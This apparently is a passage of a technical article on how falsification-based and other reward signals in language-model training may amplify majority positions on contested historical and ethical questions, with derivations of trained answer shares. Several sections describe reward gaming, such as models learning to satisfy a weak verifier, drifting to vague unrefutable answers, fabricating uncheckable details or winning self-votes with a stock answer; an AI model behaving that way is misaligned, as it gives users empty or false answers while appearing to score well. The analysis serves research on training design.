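# Falsification-based training signals on contested questions and consensus bias in language models

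## Falsification-based training signals and contested questions

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape its answers partly through rewards, numerical scores that determine which outputs further training makes more likely. A falsification-based signal is a reward that drops when a check finds a claim refuted or unsupported, and stays the same or rises when the claim passes. The term covers a family of rewards rather than a single established method. Such rewards are appealing for questions with settled answers because the model makes fewer false claims. But much of history, geopolitics and ethics consists of contested questions, on which informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, a definition is in dispute or values differ. A check that cannot settle such a question may still return a score that changes the model. The concern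 is that the change favours whichever position appears most often in the training texts.

### Where the reward comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns a high probability to each token (a word or part of one) given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) expresses this as maximising $\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. This sum depends on how often a claim appears in the corpus, not on whether it is true. Unless developers remove the duplicates, ten thousand pages that repeat a claim contribute ten thousand times, while one dissenting page contributes once. The relative frequency of positions therefore influences the model before any reward is used.

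Reinforcement learning follows, usually after a round in which the model imitates example answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread. If six of eight answers pass a check worth one point, the average is 0.75; each passing answer gets a mild push upwards (about +0.6) and each failing one a stronger push downwards (about −1.7). Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the usual objective as

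$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from that of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The objective therefore still depends on any leanings the starting model acquired in pretraining.

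The score can come from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an output passes. In the simplest version, described in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), the verifier gives 1 when the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The score can also be based on a program's test results or a set of retrieved documents, and all of these count as verifiable rewards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a weak or biased verifier may reward wrong solutions, so the model learns to satisfy the verifier instead of solving the task.

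Developers can train a reward model without reference answers. They use pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and train the model until its scores predict the choices. In the standard form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $e^{r_i}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the scores reflect preferences, they penalise a false claim only to the extent that the people or models who made the choices noticed the error and cared about it.

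A discriminator is a model trained to tell two kinds of text apart, and its score serves as the reward. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one to distinguish human-written outputs from model outputs, and multiplied its score by a verifiable reward. When the task was to repair faulty programs, where tests exist, the discriminator alone kept the repairs small and human-looking but did not improve accuracy. Training on the product of the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. A discriminator can also separate true statements from false ones, but then someone has to judge which statements are true to label its training data.

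Developers mix these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical account of an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a reward model that compares answers that cannot be verified. Responses with fabricated citations or overconfident claims score zero, which adds a falsification-based element to the part of training that has no answer key. A learned score does not necessarily match expert judgment in that part of training. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf model judges gave expert human writing systematically less credit than fluent model prose. That finding concerns writing quality and does not establish whether the same judges also undervalue experts' positions.

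### A reward for escaping contradiction

Chen and colleagues built the clearest falsification-based signal in recent work. Their verifier is a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and passages from web pages. It returns 1 if it finds no contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 0 otherwise. Under its instructions, omissions are not errors, and an answer may add information missing from the passages as long as nothing contradicts it. Wrong figures, dates, attributions and causes count as errors.

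On factual questions, the method reduced the share of incorrect claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of incorrect short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. Much of the drop in incorrect short answers came from abstention. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about more and less famous entities, Chen and colleagues found that the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. The tests covered biographies, descriptions of real-world entities and science questions, and none was designed around contested questions.

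Two details of the design matter for contested questions. First, Chen and colleagues took the prompts from a collection of conversations between users and OpenAI models, and found the evidence pages by searching the web with the stored response, which they treated as the ground truth. A search based on one answer tends to return pages that agree with it. Second, they gave the verifier only two possible verdicts and no rule for pages that contradict each other. If the verifier followed its instruction literally, it would fail every definite answer when the pages conflict and pass a vague one. If the pages all took one side, it would fail only answers that take the other side.

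Other designs give the judge more verdicts to choose from. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries written by a model, adds a strict rule that claims the evidence doesn't address are "insufficient", never "refuted". Without this rule, a naive judge confuses the two and overcounts false claims. *OpenFC* (2026) distinguishes insufficient evidence from credible evidence that materially disagrees. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program enforces this distinction after the judge replies by requiring a verdict of conflicting evidence when passages point in opposite directions.

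Such enforcement has a purpose, because judges underuse the conflict verdict without it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Although the prompt described the conflict verdict in detail and demonstrated it three times, four language models answered "supports" or "refutes" on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims, and a panel of three judges did so on 18.7%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification for lung patients wearing N-95 masks for long periods, but the panel returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence was two-sided, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Nobody has independently validated the dataset's conflict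 labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, if such a judge determined the reward, it would reward one side of an open question and penalise the other. These rates don't show whether it would favour the common side or the rare one.

### What a failed check refutes

The language of falsification comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of observations can prove a universal law, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. Most claims in history and geopolitics are not universal laws, so this reason for trusting refutations above confirmations has little force for them. For example, a signed copy in an archive supports the singular claim "Both governments signed in June 1919" as directly as it refutes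 a rival date.

Popper's demand for risk applies better to training. He held that a theory earns credit for passing a test only if it could have failed. A reward for avoiding contradiction gives a safe, empty statement as much credit as a bold claim that turns out to be right. Chen and colleagues saw this happen. When the penalty for departing from the starting model was weak, training with their reward drifted towards overly short answers. A rival reward, based on the share of claims that were supported, produced high-level, trivially true statements. Scoring falsifiability directly has proved hard. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, describes one attempt, which measured how much a response helped a second model predict outside information such as web search results. Different predictor models agreed only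 to a limited extent, and the measure did not correlate with an established ranking of models by users' votes.

The physicist Pierre Duhem identified the main difficulty before Popper's book: nobody tests a hypothesis alone. If a hypothesis $H$ and the auxiliary assumptions $A$ needed to derive a prediction together imply the prediction $O$, and $O$ fails, then at least one of $H$ and $A$ is false. But "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," as Duhem wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, including "geography and history", and philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

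When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated, they postulated another planet, Vulcan. No such planet existed, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the anomaly.

In a retrieval-based reward, $H$ is the model's claim, and $A$ includes the assumptions that the retrieved pages are accurate and relevant and that the verifier has read them correctly. A contradiction shows that $H$ or something in $A$ is wrong, but the formula penalizes only $H$. If a model gives a death toll from a local parish register and the retrieved pages repeat a different figure from an army's communiqué, a reward of zero amounts to a decision to trust the army. Popper accepted that every test "must stop at some basic statement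 or other which we decide to accept", and compared that acceptance to a jury's verdict, which follows a procedure and can still be mistaken. In a retrieval-based reward, a search engine's ranking largely determines which statements are accepted.

Still, not every refutation is arbitrary. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that radical conclusions about science rest on sliding from weak forms of underdetermination to much stronger ones, and the same objection applies to radical conclusions about verifiers. For a well-documented date, the auxiliary assumptions are about as secure as anything in history, but they become less secure as disagreement about the sources grows.

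Even when all the auxiliary assumptions are correct, the evidence can fit several answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but four combinations that include both fruits are possible. A falsification-based reward rules out the six-orange answer and scores the remaining answers equally, so the choice among them depends on the rest of the objective, above all on the starting model.

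### Why informed people disagree

*Writing-Zero* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum from mathematics and code, where a checker works, to creative writing, where none does. Most contested questions don't fit at a single point on this spectrum, because a document could refute only some of their parts.

| Question | Why informed people disagree | What a document check can refute |
|---|---|---|
| The date of a treaty | They rarely do, once "date" has a fixed sense | A wrong date |
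| A disputed death toll | Incomplete evidence; often also which deaths to count | Figures outside the range that the records allow |
| Whether an event was a genocide | Disputed definition; incomplete evidence of intent | Invented orders, misdated killings, misquoted law |
| Who rightfully holds a territory | Differing values, mixed with disputed facts and legal terms | A false account of a census, treaty or annexation |
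| Whether euthanasia is permissible | Differing values | A false statement of what a law allows or how often doctors use it |

The Treaty of Versailles is the settled case for comparison, though even its date needs a little care because the treaty is dated June 1919 but entered into force in January 1920. Better records would narrow a dispute over a death toll, and in such disputes a verifier does best to penalise overconfidence and impossible figures.

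Claims about genocide are harder to verify because the definition is disputed. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, while some scholars use wider definitions that include political groups. A verifier has to adopt one definition before it can check a claim, and for some events that choice determines the result. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) treats this sort of disagreement as useful for knowledge because it lets people with different background beliefs and values question one another. A reward that fixes one definition removes the opportunity for that questioning.

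People can accept all the documentary evidence on territory or euthanasia and still disagree about what should follow. In a territorial dispute, one person may give priority to long residence, another to the wishes of the present inhabitants, and another to legal title. The philosopher John Rawls wrote of "burdens of judgment". *Burdens of judgment* (2015) describes these as considerations that explain why reasonable disagreement persists. If Rawls was right, persistent disagreement does not show that one party has failed to check its facts. This is why some researchers train models to present several positions, match a population's spread of views, or answer from a named perspective.

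Fact-checking research already has a rough counterpart to this sorting. *RefusalBench* (2025) separates ambiguity, contradiction and missing information in the documents given to a model, and requires a different kind of refusal for each. A single pass-or-fail reward cannot represent these differences.

### Majority, expert consensus and truth

Critics often say that a model "follows the consensus", but the phrase can refer to the corpus majority or to expert consensus. The corpus majority is the position stated most often in the training texts, while expert consensus is the position held by most people with relevant expertise. These positions can differ, and either or both can be wrong.

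*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the gap between corpus majority and truth with an imaginary chatbot of 1543, trained on vast amounts of church text and asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth moves round the Sun. The chatbot honestly answers no, because that is the answer in its training text. Expert consensus can also differ from truth. Astronomers had excellent grounds for relying on Newton's theory to explain Mercury's orbit, but the theory was false. Corpus majority and expert consensus diverge when a claim is copied faster than it is researched. For example, thousands of web pages might repeat one newspaper reporter's early estimate of a battle's death toll, while the few historians who have worked through the burial records agree on a much lower figure.

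That case also shows how to measure consensus bias, the tendency to give a position more weight for being common, beyond what the evidence warrants. Suppose an experimenter adds texts that state a position to the training data. Let $\Delta p$ be the resulting change in the weight that the trained model gives the position, measured for instance by the share of its answers that take it, and let $\Delta w$ be the change that the added texts justify. Consensus bias is $\Delta p - \Delta w$. If the added texts are verbatim copies, $\Delta w$ is zero and any increase is bias. If they are independent reports from witnesses, some increase is justified, and the experimenter has to argue for a value of $\Delta w$. Justifying that value takes most of the effort in a real corpus, which mixes copies with independent reports.

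Measuring amplification doesn't require such a judgement. Amplification is the increase in the share of outputs that take the majority position, relative to the share in the starting model or in the corpus. Suppose 60% of the relevant texts take the majority position, as do 65% of the starting model's answers and 85% of the trained model's answers. Amplification is then 20 percentage points relative to the starting model and 25 relative to the corpus. Researchers need to state which baseline they use and how they count an answer that reports both positions. Amplification can be an improvement. If the evidence makes the majority position almost certain, moving from 65% to 85% brings the model closer to what the evidence supports.

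That will happen often, because following expert consensus is usually good policy for anyone who cannot examine the evidence directly. Experts have seen more of the evidence, and their independent errors tend to cancel. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Forecasting provides some evidence for this too. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports Brier scores of 0.20 to 0.27 for a range of language models and 0.15 for a human crowd. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The comparison is limited, since a crowd of forecasters differs from a panel of historians and forecasting questions eventually get answers. The arithmetic also fails when experts share errors. If five historians all relied on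 the same forged register, their agreement is no better evidence than one historian's opinion. On a question of value, knowing the facts also gives experts no special authority over what matters most.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal analysis uses a reward's formula to derive which answers would score best. It can prove that a given reward scores two unrefuted positions equally, or that it must score one higher. The result holds only under the derivation's assumptions, such as a faultless verifier or training that reaches its optimum, and it does not estimate how large the effect would be in a real model.

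Controlled training experiments can supply that estimate. Researchers train models that differ only in the reward or the mix of texts, so they can attribute any difference in the results to that change. They usually need a known answer to score the outcome, so much of the best-controlled work uses mathematics. This work shows whether a reward can amplify the answer a model already gives most often. Researchers need further argument to extend the results to questions without an answer key and to models far larger than most of those in the experiments.

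In trials with judges, people or models assess arguments, and researchers record whether the judges' verdicts move towards the correct answer. These trials provide evidence on whether judges can tell a sound refutation from a persuasive one, as many proposed signals assume, and can test whether judges' prior beliefs interfere. The trials do not show what long training on the verdicts would do to a model, because they do not include that optimisation.

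Observing released models comes closest to the questions people care about, because anyone can ask a commercial chatbot about a border or a massacre, but it cannot establish why a model answers as it does. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026), a critique of claims that language models have made scientific discoveries, lists obstacles that also apply here: outsiders cannot search the training data, continuous updates prevent replication, and counterfactuals are missing. A model that repeats the majority view of a disputed border may have learned it from pretraining, human raters or a verifier, and its answers alone cannot show which.

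## What the reward formulas predict when no answer can be refuted

For a single question, the training objective (expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model) has an exact solution. The solution shows how a reward would change the balance between rival positions if training ran to completion, even when no check can refute any of them.

### How a reward shifts the shares

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that take position $y$, $\pi(y)$ the share after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. The best shares are those that maximise

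$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

while still adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the usual device for such a constraint. Setting the derivative for each share to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

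and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

A position's new share is its old share times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the shares sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this solution is unique, because the objective equals $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and the solution $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

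Suppose a starting model is asked who was responsible for the First World War. It mainly blames Germany and Austria-Hungary in 60% of its answers, spreads the blame over all the great powers in 30%, and mainly blames Russia and France in 10%. These shares are invented and are not based on how historians divide or who is right. Let β be 0.2.

If the check refutes none of the three positions, all three earn the same reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is therefore identical for all three and cancels, so the shares stay at 60, 30 and 10. In this case, a falsification-based reward that works perfectly does not amplify the majority position, but it also does not reduce that position's share if the starting model gave it too much weight.

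If the reward is the share of sources that support a position, and the sources divide as the model's answers do, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The corresponding factors are about 20.1, 4.5 and 1.6, which move the answers' shares from 60, 30 and 10 percent to about 89, 10 and 1 percent. The balance of sources already shaped the starting model in pretraining, so this reward counts it a second time.

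A verifier whose reference answer records the majority view would give a reward of 1 to the majority position and 0 to the others. The majority's factor is then $e^5$, about 148, and its share rises to 99.6%. Moving every answer to that position would raise the expected reward from 0.6 to 1 and add only about 0.1 to the divergence penalty. The table gives the three shares, in per cent, for other values of β.

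| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, because nothing is refuted | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Share of sources in support | 68, 25, 7 | 89, 10, 1 | 99.9, 0.1, under 0.1 |
| 1 for the majority position only | 80, 15, 5 | 99.6, 0.3, 0.1 | over 99.9 for the majority |

Developers often set β far lower than these values. Damani and colleagues used 0.001 when they trained a model to write stories. At that setting, if one position earns 0.01 points more than its rival, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against that rival by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The neutral result in the first row therefore holds only if the rewards are almost exactly equal.

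Scores may differ between positions even when the main question is open, because answers also contain details that a check can refute. Suppose the check finds a wrong date or a misquotation in 20% of the answers that take either of the two more common positions and in 50% of those that take the rarest, perhaps because its defenders rely on more archival detail. An answer with such an error scores 0 and any other scores 1. With β at 0.2, the shares become about 62%, 31% and 7%, although nobody has refuted the rarest position. A verifier that judges positions on open questions right or wrong, as the fact-checking judges in Xu's trials often did, would shift the shares much further.

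The divergence penalty keeps minority answers from disappearing entirely, but they can still become very rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. With the majority-only reward, however, the position that began with 10% of the answers ends up with about one in 900 answers.

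*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the divergence penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards. Without a divergence penalty, the source-share reward would then give the three positions 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the answers. Equal rewards would give each position a third, regardless of how strong the case for it is.

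### Vague answers and invented details

A reward that only punishes refuted claims favours claims that are hard to refute. For example, the claim that the German government decided on a general war on 5 July 1914 implies the vaguer claim that German decisions contributed to the war. Any evidence that refutes the vague claim also refutes the specific one, but evidence about what happened on 5 July could refute the specific claim alone. A consistent verifier therefore never gives the vague claim a lower expected reward, and usually gives it a higher one. The extreme case is a sentence such as "the causes of the war were complex", which no document could contradict.

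Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers are evasive in this way and the rest divide 6:3:1 among the three positions. Each definite answer has a 30% chance of failing the check, depending on which pages the search returns, and the evasive answer always passes. With β at 0.2, evasive answers rise from 5% to 19% of the total, and with β at 0.05 they exceed 95%. The definite answers still divide 6:3:1 in both cases, but with β at 0.2 the majority position's share of all answers falls from 57% to about 49%. A researcher who counted only that share could mistake the increase in evasive answers for a reduction in consensus bias.

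Length matters in the same way when an answer loses the whole reward for a single contradiction, as in the design by Chen and colleagues. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of failing, a one-claim answer passes 97% of the time and a ten-claim answer passes 74% of the time. This fits the drift towards overly short answers that Chen and colleagues observed.

A reward for informative content can offset the pull towards vagueness. Add a bonus $\gamma c(y)$, where $c(y)$ measures how much an answer tells the reader and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. A definite answer then beats an evasive one when

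$$\gamma\,(c_{\text{definite}}-c_{\text{evasive}})>\text{the difference in their chances of refutation}.$$

But the choice of measure can favour common or rare positions. If $c$ is the fraction of the three positions that an answer excludes, it is two thirds for each definite answer and zero for the evasive one. Definite answers earn a higher reward than the evasive one whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.45, and the bonus does not change the balance among the three.

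If $c$ is instead the answer's improbability under the starting model, $-\log\pi_0(y)$, each new share is proportional to the old share raised to the power $1-\gamma/\beta$. For the three definite positions, with equal chances of refutation, a bonus of $\gamma=0.1$ gives shares of about 47%, 33% and 19%. At $\gamma=0.2$ the shares are equal, and above that the rarest position becomes the most common simply because it was rare. Rewarding answers for how well they help predict outside text, a measure tried in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, may have the opposite effect, because an answer that agrees with most of the text will often help predict more of it.

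A content bonus also rewards fabrication. A model could describe a private conversation between two ministers in July 1914, and no surviving document might contradict it. Requiring sources to support a claim would stop this, but if the reward rises with the number of supporting sources, the shares again become 89, 10 and 1. In principle, a verifier could avoid both problems with a threshold, giving the same reward to every position that at least one competent source supports. This would keep the shares at 60, 30 and 10. The verifier would still have to find a competent source for the rare position and judge that source's competence without counting how many others agree with it.

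### When abstaining pays

Another way to stop a model from guessing is to let it decline. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of matching the label, its expected reward is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1.$$

Answering therefore has a positive expected score when $p$ exceeds one half. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points instead of one, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, so a penalty of three points raises it to 75%.

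The three-valued reward can discourage guessing because abstaining earns 0 rather than −1. If abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two sampled answers, one an abstention and the other false. The two-valued reward gives both −1, so neither is above the group's average and the training step cannot favour the abstention. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0, which is above the average, so the training step can favour it.

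The probability $p$ is the chance that an answer matches the label, which may not match the truth. For a question such as the one about 1914, the label may record only what most annotators thought. Suppose one annotator labels each such question, and annotators split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers. The majority answer then earns 0.2 on average, and the other two earn −0.4 and −0.8. If the starting model abstains 10% of the time and otherwise splits its answers 6:3:1, training with β at 0.2 raises the majority answer to about 91% of all responses and lowers abstentions to 6%.

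Pooling the annotators' views makes this worse. Suppose the leading position has only 45% support. With one annotator per question, asserting it earns −0.1 on average, so abstaining is better. If a large panel votes and the dataset keeps only the winner, the label is almost always the leading position, and the expected reward for asserting it approaches 1. Pooling hides the disagreement that should have made the model cautious, though it would be sensible if the annotators were making independent errors about a fact.

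*TruthRL* includes a test for questions that a model cannot answer, but the test would probably miss contested ones. It samples 256 responses and marks a question as outside the model's knowledge if none is correct. A position that the model gives 10% of the time would almost certainly appear among 256 responses, so the 1914 question would count as known whichever of the three positions the label recorded. If the label is one of those positions, an accurate report that historians disagree cannot earn the full point. The verifier can score it only as an abstention, worth 0, or as an error, worth −1.

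### Discriminators that compare human and generated text

With a discriminator, the reward for a position can fall as the model uses it more. Let $p(z)$ be the share of human texts that take position $z$ and $q(z)$ the share of generated texts that do. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both kinds, the standard training loss leads it to choose the score $D(z)$ that maximises

$$p(z)\log D(z)+q(z)\log(1-D(z)).$$

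Setting the derivative $p/D-q/(1-D)$ to zero gives $D^*=p/(p+q)$, which is the probability that a text with position $z$ came from a human. Damani and colleagues take this result from the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks and use $D$ itself as the reward.

Suppose the human texts divide 60, 30 and 10 percent among three positions, and the generator has drifted to 89, 10 and 1 percent. The discriminator then scores the positions 0.40, 0.75 and 0.91, so the positions the generator underproduces score highest. Every position scores one half only when $q=p$, and the generator then gains nothing by changing its mix. At any other mix, it can improve by producing more of a higher-scoring position.

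The average reward also peaks at the human proportions. It is $\sum_z pq/(p+q)$, and since $(p-q)^2\ge 0$, each term is at most $(p+q)/4$. The sum is therefore at most one half, which it reaches only when $p$ and $q$ match everywhere. At equilibrium the generator reproduces the 60, 30 and 10 split in its human texts without amplifying the majority. It also reproduces any errors in those proportions, including any weight that a position gained from repeated copying.

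A discriminator that separates true statements from false ones does not lower a position's score when that position becomes common in the model's output. The best such discriminator scores each position by the probability that labellers called it true. If 60%, 30% and 10% of labellers endorsed the three positions, those figures become fixed rewards and again produce output shares of 89%, 10% and 1%.

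A penalty for moving away from the starting model also shifts the equilibrium. Suppose the human texts split 40, 40 and 20 percent, while the starting model still splits 60, 30 and 10. With β at 0.2, the equilibrium is about 49, 36 and 15, between the two mixtures.

The discriminator can only push the model to match human writing on features it sees. For stories, Damani and colleagues gave it short summaries covering plot, style and tone. If a summary of a history essay omitted who the writer blamed, the discriminator would not affect that choice. Still, their results suggest that a discriminator can limit amplification in practice. When a model judge alone decided the reward, more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the overall mix of traits closer to that of human stories than using the judge alone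 or adding any of the divergence penalties they tried. These results for stories may not carry over to positions on history, however, and the equilibrium argument assumes that the discriminator is always optimal. When theirs read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories varied widely during training.

### Majority votes among a model's own answers

Some researchers use no outside evidence and reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) analyse the majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to the most frequent answer in a sample and 0 to the rest. According to their proposition, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer, $y^*$, converges to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is right.

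The proof simplifies the model by giving each possible answer its own adjustable parameter, and leaves out the divergence penalty. Since every other answer earns zero, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y^*$ as follows:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y^*)\approx\log\pi_t(y^*)+\eta\,\pi_t(y^*)\,\|\nabla\log\pi_t(y^*)\|^2.$$

The added term is positive as long as other answers have any probability, so the log-probability keeps rising. It cannot exceed zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it reaches that limit.

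Their argument needs two repairs. First, a rising quantity with an upper bound converges, but not necessarily to that bound. This gap can be closed in their setting because the squared length in the formula is at least $(1-\pi_t(y^*))^2$. While the probability stays any fixed distance below 1, each step adds at least a fixed amount, so the probability cannot level off below 1. *Co-RL* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that, when a question has two possible answers, a correct answer whose share starts below one half keeps losing share until it vanishes.

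Second, the proof assumes that the model's most likely answer wins every vote, which small samples do not guarantee. If the model draws three answers from the 60, 30 and 10 mix and breaks ties at random, the majority position wins about 68% of the votes and the others win 25% and 6%. Individual training steps can therefore move the model away from the majority position, but that position still wins more often than its 60% share of answers. *PowerFlow* (2026) uses these average rewards, without the noise of real sampling, to prove convergence on the starting model's most likely answer, provided that one answer leads and every answer starts with some probability. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also derives convergence on the initial majority, but explicitly assumes that this majority stays stable.

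EMPO, one of the methods that He and colleagues list, groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards each answer by its group's share of the sample. This is the source-share reward with the model's own answers in place of sources. In the invented example, one round raises the majority position's share from 60% to 89%. A second round, which starts from the new shares and uses them as the rewards, raises it to 99.8%. Even if the divergence penalty stays tied to the original model, the share settles at about 99.5% over repeated rounds.

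He and colleagues find that this sharpening helps when a model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it does not. In mathematics, an answer key can distinguish the two cases. The convergence argument does not depend on a correct answer, so it applies unchanged to the 1914 question, where no answer key could show whether training had helped. The winning answer need not be a serious position. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can win the vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. A stock phrase about complex causes could likewise win the vote on history questions.

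### Where real training departs from the formulas

The shares calculated from the tilting formula assume full optimisation. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) restates the training objective as reducing the distance from the optimum $\pi^*$. Developers normally stop before that distance reaches zero, so a real run with the source-share reward might leave the majority at 70% instead of 89%. The formulas therefore predict the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

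A neutral reward can also stop being neutral when the model cannot represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. The ideal result keeps the starting model's proportions among the valid outputs. If the model cannot reach it and β is small, producing one valid output almost every time may score better than a varied mix that includes occasional failures. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, but it suggests how training could amplify the majority position without rewarding agreement. Concentrating on one answer incurs a divergence penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_0(y))$, which is lowest for the answer that was most common at the start. If each of the three positions had one standard wording, settling on the majority's would incur the smallest penalty.

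Measurements are consistent with some loss of variety. In *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence it targeted, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly. That second measure is sensitive to answers that the starting model gave and the trained model has dropped. The experiments concern reasoning, so the lost variety was in ways of solving problems.

Some developers reverse the direction of the penalty for this reason. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that case and shows that it still concentrates on the highest-reward option when the reward gap is large relative to β. In the invented example, the majority-only reward then gives shares of about 93, 5 and 2 instead of 99.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Equal rewards still leave the shares unchanged. *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent training methods that drop the penalty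 altogether. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward position, even if its reward is only slightly higher, and when all positions earn the same reward the objective does not favour any mix.

Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales rewards within each group of answers, so tiny differences in how a verifier treats two positions can have much larger effects than the raw rewards suggest. If four answers in a group score 0.60 and four score 0.61, the rescaled differences are almost the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1.

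Finally, the derivation treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so rewarding its answer about 1914 can change its answers to other questions, and errors that share a pattern may not cancel out.

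## Pretraining experiments with contradictory texts

When a check refutes none of the rival positions, a well-designed reward does not change the probabilities the starting model gives them. Those probabilities come from pretraining on texts that contradict one another. A model might reproduce the proportions in its corpus, so that a position found in 60% of the relevant texts gets 60% of the probability. Pretraining might instead favour true claims for some reason other than how often they appear, or give common claims more probability than their share of the texts. To tell these possibilities apart, some researchers write the contradictory texts themselves, so that they know exactly how often each claim appears.

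### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) from scratch on mathematical problems. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so neither kind of solution had an advantage in frequency.

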